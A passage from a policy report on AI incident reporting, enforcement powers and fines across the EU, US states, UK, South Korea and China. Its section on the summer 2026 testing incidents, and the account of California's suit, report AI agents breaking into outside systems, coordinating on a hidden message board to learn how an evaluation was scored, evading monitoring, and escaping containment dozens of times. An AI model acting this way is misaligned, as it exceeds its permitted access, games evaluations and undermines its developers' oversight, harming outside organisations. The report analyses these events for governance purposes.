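| A month after the fuller NIS2 report | Final NIS2 report, including the likely root cause | No equivalent |

A US company with listed shares would also have four business days to tell investors after deciding the incident was material. CIRCIA might not apply even if a final rule were in effect, because it defines incidents mainly in terms of unauthorised acts, and in this case the company's own software failed.

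Three EU duties don't apply yet. Article 26 of the AI Act will require the water company to tell the vendor about an incident, and Article 73 will require the vendor to report it. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires a first report within 24 hours, but the duty starts ten months after the government notifies a company that it is a critical entity, so a company notified in July 2026 must report from May 2027.

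If the agent were high-risk and Article 73 did apply, the vendor might, strangely, have to report the leaked file but not the city's water outage. The water came back after six hours, so it is hard to call the disruption irreversible, and the two-day deadline would probably not apply. The file leaked on a forum could count as a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, which include data protection, and the vendor would then have 15 days to report it.

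The model's developer would probably report nothing in California, since nobody was injured and the damage is far below a billion dollars. If the developer signed the EU Code, it might have to report the leak within 15 days of learning that its model was involved. But the water company has no obligation to tell the developer, and the vendor may prefer not to.

An EU authority could therefore wait about a month for a report that must give the likely cause and so identify the agent. None of the US reports in the table is expressly required to mention AI.

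### The summer 2026 testing incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

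Anthropic disclosed three cases on 30 July and a fourth by 9 September. In each, a Claude model got into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test it had been told was a simulation. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt to hide their actions. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen similar events of its own that summer.

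It is surprisingly hard to find a law that required the developers to report any of this.

The AI Act may not require a developer to report a break-in that its model carries out during testing. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text includes the Article 2(8) exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, which wouldn't cover a developer testing a model it already sells. Even without the exemption, the developer would need to have caused a "serious incident", and a break-in that injures nobody and damages little probably isn't one. The Code's five-day category for serious cybersecurity breaches is a closer match, if it includes attacks by a model as well as attacks on one.

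Nobody was hurt, so SB 53's triggers for lost control and stolen weights aren't met. The deception trigger is more likely to apply in OpenAI's case. Agents that coordinate on a hidden message board are arguably evading their developer's monitoring, and a hacking test isn't obviously "designed to elicit" that. OpenAI could answer that the agents weren't deceiving anyone, or that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The deception argument is weaker for Anthropic's four cases, given the finding on concealment. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, may reveal more facts. New York's law wasn't in force, and the UK doesn't require developers to report such incidents.

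The organisations whose systems the agents entered may have had their own reporting duties, even though they knew least about what had happened. For example, if an agent reached personal data held by one of them, that organisation might have had 72 hours to tell a European data protection authority.

The developers may also have filed confidential reports. California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The public learned what it knows about these incidents from organisations that chose to publish. A developer that kept a similar break-in secret would have had a fairly good argument that it broke no reporting law.

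## Who can punish a breach, and has anyone been punished?

By early December 2026, no authority had publicly fined a developer under a law written for frontier AI. The EU gained the power to do so only in August. California has had that power since January, but it sued OpenAI in November under much older laws. Companies have paid penalties over AI used in lending, banking and transport, for breaking ordinary rules on deception, discrimination and reporting.

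### Who enforces the EU AI Act?

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models on the Commission's behalf, and no national authority can fine a developer under Article 53 or 55. National market surveillance authorities oversee most high-risk systems. The authority is normally the country's medical-device authority for a diagnostic tool, and for a bank's credit-scoring system, the financial supervisor that already inspects the bank.

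Splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could slow an investigation. If a hospital's triage tool failed because of a fault in the underlying model, the national authority could order the tool off the market, but it would need the AI Office's help to find out whether the model's developer had met its obligations.

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline. Denmark had its law ready on time, and Finland's took effect in January 2026. Ireland named authorities in September 2025 while it was still preparing the law that would let them impose fines. A country that has named an authority may therefore still be unable to punish a breach. These delays matter less now that the 2026 amendment has postponed the high-risk duties.

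### From a letter to a withdrawal

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give the Commission four main powers over a model's developer:

1. It can demand documents and information by a set date.
2. It can test the model if the documents aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. The developer may have to provide access through its programming interface or hand over source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work.
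3. It can require the developer to comply with its duties or, if an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
4. It can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses one of these "requests" (the articles' term). It can also settle a case by making the developer's promises legally binding. These powers are unusual. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body without the power to act on its findings.

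National authorities will have similar powers over high-risk systems. They can inspect the provider's documents and training data, and can get the source code if other ways of checking the system have failed. If a system presents a risk, they can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it.

### How large can an EU fine be?

The European Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion, or about eleven days' revenue.

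The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €200 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 7.5% of its turnover, because 3% would be €6 million. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. The actual fine must reflect how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce, cancel or increase it.

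Hospitals, banks and utilities face several other ceilings, some of which already apply.

| Breach | Highest fine | Who imposes it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI practice banned by the AI Act | €35 million or 7% of turnover | National authority |
| High-risk duties, from December 2027 | €15 million or 3% | National authority |
| Most serious data protection breaches | €20 million or 4% | Data protection authority |
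| Security duties of the most important NIS2 operators | At least €10 million or 2%, depending on national law | National cyber authority |

The limit in each row is the higher figure, except for small companies under the AI Act, whose limit is the lower one. Each member state decides whether its authorities can fine public bodies under the AI Act, so whether a public hospital can be fined may depend on the country.

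In 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 under data protection law. The company's software had rejected credit card applications, and the company had failed to explain the decisions properly to customers who asked.

### What has the AI Office done since August?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 companies had received them. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes two sets of questions, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second set is aimed particularly at companies that had not joined voluntary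 talks with the Office or published summaries of their training data.

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's testing incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported in October. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Office had found the two companies' voluntarily published documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the questions concerned "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

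Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The main difficulty is the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. But a developer can be punished just for answering a request for information falsely or incompletely, so such requests are useful even while the Act's coverage is disputed. A company confident that the Act doesn't apply could challenge the request itself, but at considerable risk.

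The Commission has not announced a fine, but four months would be very fast for one. Staffing is a more lasting problem. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each company that received a request, and each developer can assign far more engineers and lawyers to its case.

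Enforcing the Act against frontier developers is also politically fragile, according to the analyst Anton Leicht, whose view Schwab and colleagues discuss. Nearly all of these developers are American or Chinese, so a large fine could easily become a trade dispute. The early requests are a modest sign that the Commission is willing to act, but asking questions is much less politically risky than withdrawing a popular model would be.

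### What happens to a US firm that ignores guidance?

Under rules they adopted in 2021, the main US banking agencies cannot take enforcement action based on guidance alone, but their examiners can cite guidance as an example of safe conduct. If a bank's payments agent kept sending money to the wrong accounts, the OCC could use its AI framework to illustrate what a careful bank might have done, but it would have to base any enforcement action on an unsafe practice or a violation of law.

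Most cases never reach a public order or a fine. Examiners first tell the bank privately to correct the problem, and a poor examination rating can restrict its plans to expand. If the bank doesn't improve, the agency can issue a public order that requires specific changes. The maximum fine is about $12,000 a day for ordinary violations and about $2.5 million a day for the worst knowing violations.

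Similarly, if a company sells a diagnostic chatbot without clearance, the FDA charges it with selling an unauthorised device, whatever the guidance on decision-support software recommends. The first public step is often a warning letter, which carries no fine but normally gives the company 15 working days to reply. The FDA can then ask a court to seize the product or stop its sale, and can order a recall if the device could well cause death or serious harm.

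The FDA rarely needs to order a recall, because manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily. A 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* linked 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls. A device maker is therefore much more likely to have to pull or repair a faulty product than to pay a fine.

In 2019, NERC fined a utility, widely reported to be Duke Energy, $10 million for 127 violations of NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards for the electric grid. The case didn't involve AI, but the same standards cover AI that runs on protected grid equipment.

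The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly. It has no such power over banks, and little over non-profit hospitals. A first offence usually leads to an order about future conduct, with large fines only if the company breaks it. The agency has also become more lenient. In December 2025 it cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's AI policy.

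State attorneys general have similar consumer protection powers and have used them more readily against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation over harms it attributes to ChatGPT (PPC Land, 2026). By November at least eight states were suing the company over its chatbot, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Those cases are unresolved.

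### Which cases have ended?

Four completed US cases involved automated or AI systems in banking, healthcare, lending and transport.

| Company | What the authorities alleged or found | Law used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Digit, 2022 | An app that moved customers' money into savings caused overdrafts, despite a promise that it wouldn't | Federal consumer finance law | $2.7 million penalty, plus refunds |
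| Pieces Technologies, 2024 | It probably overstated the accuracy of a generative AI tool that summarised hospital patients' records | Texas consumer protection law | No payment; promises about future claims and disclosures |
| Cruise, 2024 | It left out of crash reports that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian | Federal crash-reporting order and criminal law | $1.5 million civil penalty and $500,000 criminal fine |
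| Earnest, 2025 | It failed to test its student-loan models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants | Fair lending and Massachusetts consumer protection law | $2.5 million settlement |

Pieces denied wrongdoing. Its case is the closest to frontier AI, since the product generated text about patients at several Texas hospitals. Texas objected to the error rate the company advertised. The state would have had a much weaker case if Pieces had sold the same product without making any claim about its accuracy.

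Earnest is the only one of the four that authorities accused of failing to test its models. Massachusetts could bring the case without an AI law because lending discrimination is illegal whether a model or a loan officer makes the decision. The settlement also requires Earnest to set up written policies and controls for its models.

Fines were the smaller part of the punishment for Cruise. California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars about three weeks after the crash in October 2023, and the two penalties in the table came roughly a year later. When a company needs a permit to operate, the regulator can remove the danger before it finishes investigating, but a frontier developer in California doesn't need a permit.

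### The penalties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and with reasonable grounds. New York's RAISE Act will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties.

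For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, $1 million is about 13 minutes' revenue. Penalties for several violations could add up, but it would take 1,200 violations to match the EU ceiling for a developer of that size. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed far larger federal penalties in September, of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Under their bill, which Congress hasn't passed, a violation that lasted a year would cost up to $91 million.

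The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. In February it alleged a breach over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation (Fortune, 2026). In September the group alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The second allegation should be easier to check, since it depends on whether a document exists and what OpenAI promised in its framework.

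According to Mission Local, a senior official in California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the summer's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. OpenAI then asked the state for a stricter law that includes cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

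### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The caption doesn't cite SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes.

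The deception claim is that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models in secure, closely monitored environments when it knew its safeguards were inadequate. Bonta alleges the company broke its own internal policies and missed signs weeks before the attack that its agents were escaping. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI admitted to investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

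The nuisance claim is broader. A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by the whole community, and Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in one incident, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. Other agents reached employee records at outside organisations.

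OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Bonta disputes that the company engaged constructively, saying its replies to subpoenas were mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

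A deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew at the time, so the fact that other developers' models also broke into outside systems is a weak defense. It would be a better defense against the nuisance claim if OpenAI could show that its precautions were normal for the industry, though a court could decide that the whole industry was careless.

The state is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices, repay any money it obtained improperly, and give up the profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as separate violations, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled users, the maximum would be $5 billion.

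California courts have accepted large violation counts before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on more than 120,000 violations. But the judge has wide discretion over the size of the penalty, and no court has yet decided how to count violations in a case like OpenAI's.

The case is at its first stage, and no court has tested the allegations. It could take years. A public nuisance case that California cities and counties brought against lead paint makers began in 2000 and ended in 2019 with a $305 million settlement. A judge can order interim changes sooner if the state asks for them and shows good enough reason.

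Four days before Bonta sued, four campaign groups filed their own case against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies. They seek court orders rather than money in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Unlike the state, private groups must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by letting an organisation count resources it diverted to deal with the conduct it is suing over.

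### The UK, South Korea and China

The UK can punish individual managers as well as firms. When a bank or insurer breaks a rule in a senior manager's area of responsibility, the regulators can fine the manager or ban them from the industry if they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

A failed computer migration at TSB, a British bank, is the best guide to how regulators might punish a breach involving AI. It locked many customers out of their accounts in 2018, and regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in December 2022. In April 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that TSB managed a key supplier properly. The case didn't involve AI, but an executive who let an AI agent built on an untested outside model run payments could face a similar charge.

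UK regulators can also require a firm to commission and pay for a report from an independent expert, known as a skilled person. The expert could test whether a bank's AI agent stays within its permissions. This is more an investigation than a punishment, but it can be expensive, and it gives the regulator technical evidence that its own staff might struggle to gather. Energy companies face fines of up to 10% of turnover for breaking their licence conditions. None of these powers applies to a frontier developer that only supplies a model.

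South Korea's AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000). If a developer's risk assessment under Article 32 is poor, the ministry must first order the developer to correct the problem, and can fine it only for ignoring the order. A grace period suspends most fines until at least January 2027.

Korea's privacy regulator is much tougher. In January 2025 it fined Kakao Pay, a payments company, about 6 billion won for sending customers' data to Alipay without proper consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored customers for Apple's payment service. The regulator ordered Alipay to destroy the model, and losing a model that a service depends on is harder on a company than a fine.

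Chinese authorities can order a generative AI service to correct a breach and can suspend it if the provider refuses or the case is serious. They can also have non-compliant foreign services blocked. The Cyberspace Administration reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, in the first stage of a campaign that began in April 2025. Many were small services that had skipped the required filing or offered banned functions such as face-swapping without consent. This is evidence that the authorities act often, but not that they punish unsafe behaviour by the leading models.

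### Speed, size and likelihood

The entries on likelihood are rough judgements from the record so far.

| System | Speed | Size | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, model developers | First requests took three weeks; a fine would probably take more than a year | Up to 3% of turnover | Uncertain; no fine yet |
| US, banks and device makers | Private findings and recalls can come within weeks; fines often take years | Usually thousands to millions of dollars | High if poor controls cause visible harm |
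| US states, frontier developers | Years if the company contests the case | $1 million to $3 million per violation under frontier laws; potentially far more under consumer law | Low under SB 53 so far; higher under older laws |
| UK, financial firms | Often several years | No fixed cap for firms or managers | High after a major failure |
| South Korea | Slow, because an order normally comes first | Up to 30 million won | Low during the grace period |
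| China | Can be very fast | Modest fines, but suspension can end a service | High for unfiled public services |

The fastest sanction against a frontier developer was the US export-control directive of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models off the market within hours. It wasn't formally a punishment, and the government didn't have to prove a breach first. Systems that require proof are slower, and a frontier model may be obsolete before the case ends. An order restricting a model for three months could easily cost a developer more than a fine imposed three years later.

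Banks and device makers are more exposed to regulatory action than the companies that supply their models. Their regulators can stop a product or activity for causing harm, without showing what went wrong inside the model. If a bank's agent empties customers' accounts, the bank will probably have to answer to its supervisor within days, while the developer may face only a legal claim from the bank.

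## Do binding rules change behaviour more than guidance?

Binding rules have probably changed what frontier developers write down, but there is much less evidence that they have changed what developers do. California's law is eleven months old, the EU's enforcement powers over model developers are four months old, and Bengio and colleagues thought in February that it was too early to assess how such laws affect risk. Most research therefore examines the text of official rules and company promises. This research suggests that a rule's legal form matters less than whether someone with power over a company checks what the company does.

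### What twenty jurisdictions have put in writing

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a mapping of official texts from the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions. These are the UK, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India in South and East Asia; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Israel and the UAE in the Middle East; and Australia. According to published estimates, no company based in any of the twenty had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so all of them have to govern frontier models built elsewhere.

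Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills, looking for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They used an AI model to help find and classify many of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. When a full search found no provision, the team recorded that as a result. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

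The team found 382 relevant provisions in 101 instruments. Only 85 of the provisions (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18. Ten jurisdictions have none of their own, although EU law applies directly in two of them, France and Germany. The UK has 12, all in statutes on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

| Area | Where the texts fall short |
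|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Fewer than a quarter of provisions require anyone to share the assessment with a named authority |
| Evaluation | Only 6 of 136 provisions are in binding law, and 90 provide for self-assessment |
| Prohibitions | 56% of the 127 prohibitions don't specify who would notice a breach |
| Incident reporting | Ten jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own |

The study has serious limits as evidence about behaviour. It records what the texts require, so a duty counts the same whether or not companies obey it. It leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the leading models, so it can't compare the EU's approach with the American one. It also excludes companies' voluntary commitments. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, and they acknowledge that this helps the EU look complete. They also chose the jurisdictions deliberately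 rather than at random, so the 22% isn't a worldwide estimate.

### When guidance works like a rule

Twenty-five of the 101 instruments cover a single sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. Five of the 25 cover finance, and none of those five is a statute. Yet Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of their 21 provisions as "enforceable soft law", meaning recommendations from a body that has enforcement powers. Authorities in the UAE, South Korea, the UK and Israel issued those 15. India's document contributes none because an advisory committee wrote it.

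Banks have reason to follow a financial supervisor's guidance because the supervisor already has a register of firms, regular contact with them and a mandate to prevent the harm in question. A bank that ignores the guidance can expect questions at its next meeting with the supervisor, whereas a ministry that publishes the same advice to the general public has no such meeting at which to follow up.

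It is plausible that binding rules change behaviour more than guidance, but the count of 15 doesn't prove it. The study classed a recommendation as enforceable if its issuer had enforcement powers, and didn't measure whether any bank complied. Its evidence about behaviour comes from a few experts. One described how Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now identify themselves as AI.

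If this explanation is right, guidance should work better on banks than on frontier developers, most of which have no supervisor. The OCC's framework for AI agents expressly sets no expectations for banks, but the examiners who use it will still visit them.

Authority also matters when a government tests models. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on the results, which can lead to an order restricting the model. The UK's AI Security Institute can only report a dangerous flaw. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments could close this gap by changing their institutes' mandates, without waiting for an international agreement. They recorded only legal powers, though, and an office with too few engineers may struggle to use them.

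### How well have companies kept their promises?

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded fifteen AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company scored a point on an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

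The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it in detail. Some signatories hardly develop models, so certain commitments suited them badly. More importantly, the study can't show what the commitments caused. OpenAI might have tested its models just as thoroughly without signing them.

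Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments. The 2026 White House Accord has the same weakness, since no public body checks that its audits take place.

Twenty companies promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Eight of them had not done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

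The frameworks that did appear were weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. They were low partly because the benchmark is demanding, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could already have written much better frameworks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, and a company's practice could be better or worse.

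Companies can also change a framework after publishing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of successive versions. Three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. For 64% of the material changes, the developer's own account of the revision left out which commitment had changed, how it had changed, or both. That figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the subject counts as disclosure. On the stricter measure, 70% of weakened commitments went unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

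An AI model did the first round of coding for that study, and Zhu then reviewed about a third of it individually. No second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

The most recent scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. The report found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Competition is a likely cause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when one developer lowers its standards, the others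 have a commercial reason to follow.

### Signs that the law has had an effect

While those pause promises were weakening, several companies' frameworks became more detailed. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as EU and US compliance deadlines approached. Zhu noticed that in one document Anthropic promises to publish a list of changes, with justifications, within 30 days of a material update. The wording closely follows California's SB 53.

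So companies expanded the documents that the law would soon require, but backed away from a promise that it would not require. This is the best evidence in these studies that binding rules change behaviour, but it is only suggestive, because companies also had other reasons to revise their frameworks, including more capable models. Some of the expanded frameworks still lack measurable thresholds or independent audits.

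The EU's Code of Practice and SB 53 require a developer that revises its framework to explain the revision, but not to list each changed commitment. A company can therefore comply without readers learning that it has dropped a promise. Zhu proposes requiring a full list, which would take little effort. Anthropic already publishes marked-up versions of its main safety policy that show every change to the text.

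Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index with an F, even though it is based in the EU and signed the Code. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the AI Office could enforce anything. The result therefore suggests that a binding duty may not achieve much without an active enforcer, but it doesn't show that enforcement fails.

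Research on compliance with the Code itself is at an earlier stage. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* matched documents from more than a dozen companies to safety measures in a draft of the Code, but it expressly doesn't assess whether any of them complied with the law. The mapping is still useful as a baseline, because if a company was running a test before the Code existed, its later compliance is weak evidence that the Code changed its behaviour.

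### The case for guidance

Regulators can revise guidance without going back to a legislature, which matters when developers release new models every few months. The EU's high-risk rules, by contrast, still lack most of their technical standards.

Guidance also fits how supervisors already work. A bank examiner can add questions about AI agents to the next inspection and adjust them after seeing what several banks do. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches, use one approach across several countries, and aim for more than minimising legal risk.

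The argument is strongest for tests, because a test written into law can soon become useless. Suppose that in 2023 a legislature had required medical AI to score 80% on a licensing exam. Most new models would now pass, and hospitals would learn almost nothing about how well the models treat patients. Companies might still have spent their money preparing for the exam, because the law required them to pass it.

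A legislature can make a duty binding and leave the method to guidance. The EU did roughly this with its Code of Practice. According to interface's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code matters because it is connected to the AI Act, whereas the pledges made in Seoul and under the G7's Hiroshima process are not. A developer may use a different method from the Code's but must still do some testing.

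### What guidance leaves undone

Uptake of guidance is uneven. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, looked at 75 large US money managers that had disclosed in regulatory filings that they used AI. Only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it, though others may have had policies they didn't mention. The paper also reports a LinkedIn poll in which 88% of finance professionals said they had no working framework for AI agents, but this result deserves little weight because respondents were self-selected.

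Uneven uptake of guidance can penalise careful firms. If one lender spends six months testing a loan agent and its competitor spends a week, the careful lender has higher costs and enters the market later. A binding rule puts both under the same duty, if somebody enforces it.

Guidance and voluntary arrangements can also be secret. The US framework for early government access to frontier models remains unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether a developer has followed it. Much of what developers send to the European Commission under binding rules is confidential too, but the Commission can demand evidence and punish developers that give false answers.

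Guidance gives no remedy of its own to people who are harmed. If a hospital ignores official advice on testing and its triage tool misses a heart attack, the patient can't sue for breach of the advice and would have to claim negligence instead. The guidance may then help to show what a careful hospital would have done. Ordinary law can work quite well in simple cases. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and it didn't need an AI statute to do so.

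The AI Act is only a little better on this point. People can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act doesn't entitle them to compensation. A separate EU directive on defective products is more useful to them because it expressly makes software makers liable for injuries their defective products cause, and victims don't have to prove negligence. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it.

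### What the EU's approach costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance could add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to between 5% and 9% of the system's value. The Commission also estimated that human oversight would cost the user €5,000 to €8,000 a year.

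Other estimates are much higher. *EU's AI Regulatory Pivot*, from the British research institute BISI, puts annual operating costs at about €52,000 per high-risk system. For a company with one such system and €1 million in annual revenue, that would be about 5% of revenue. A large bank with twenty systems would pay about €1 million a year, a negligible share of its revenue. All of these figures are forecasts, because the high-risk duties haven't started.

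In *The Challenges of Balancing AI Compliance and Technological Innovations in Critical Sectors*, Enkhtaivan and Uwaoma (2026) reviewed 45 articles on sectors including healthcare, finance and energy. They too found that fragmented rules and heavy compliance work hold back smaller firms, but also that weak oversight lets organisations deploy biased or poorly tested systems. They collected the articles in spring 2025, so the review can't show how the current rules work in practice.

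Raposo argues that uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time to interpret them. A single set of standards for healthcare, education and policing may also suit none of them well. These are good reasons for simpler rules and sector-specific standards, but weaker reasons for guidance, since a small company also needs expert help to follow a vague recommendation.

When Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk deadline, companies that had prepared for the original date gained little, and their competitors learned that waiting can be an advantage. Another postponement in 2027 would give companies more reason to wait.

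Anton Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile and has wider doubts about the EU's influence. According to Schwab and colleagues, Leicht argues that the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity, and that EU technology rules no longer spread abroad unnoticed as they once did. Leicht wants countries without frontier developers to concentrate on how organisations use AI.

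Most of the jurisdictions in the mapping mainly regulate how AI is used, through rules for deployers, public purchasers, online platforms and supervised firms. Much of the danger to a hospital or bank depends on how it uses the model, but a hospital can't repair a weakness that entered the model during training. A country that regulates only use relies on the developer or another government to deal with such weaknesses.

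### One model, two sets of paperwork

Supporters of the AI Act have hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because running one system is cheaper than running two. This happened to some extent with data protection. Companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems for the EU and then had little reason to maintain weaker ones elsewhere.

Christoph (2026), as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that AI is different because companies can comply differently in each market. A developer trains the model once, which is the expensive part, and can then give European customers full risk assessments and documentation while giving everyone else the minimum. A bank in Frankfurt and a bank in Chicago could run the same model but have very different information about its weaknesses.

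Iradukunda (2025) replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code apply to the model itself. Making a separate model for each market would be expensive, so the Code should become the global baseline for the companies that signed it. Christoph partly accepts this and also treats frontier models as an exception. EU rules could affect the version that everyone uses if reducing a risk means changing the model and the EU specifies its requirements early enough.

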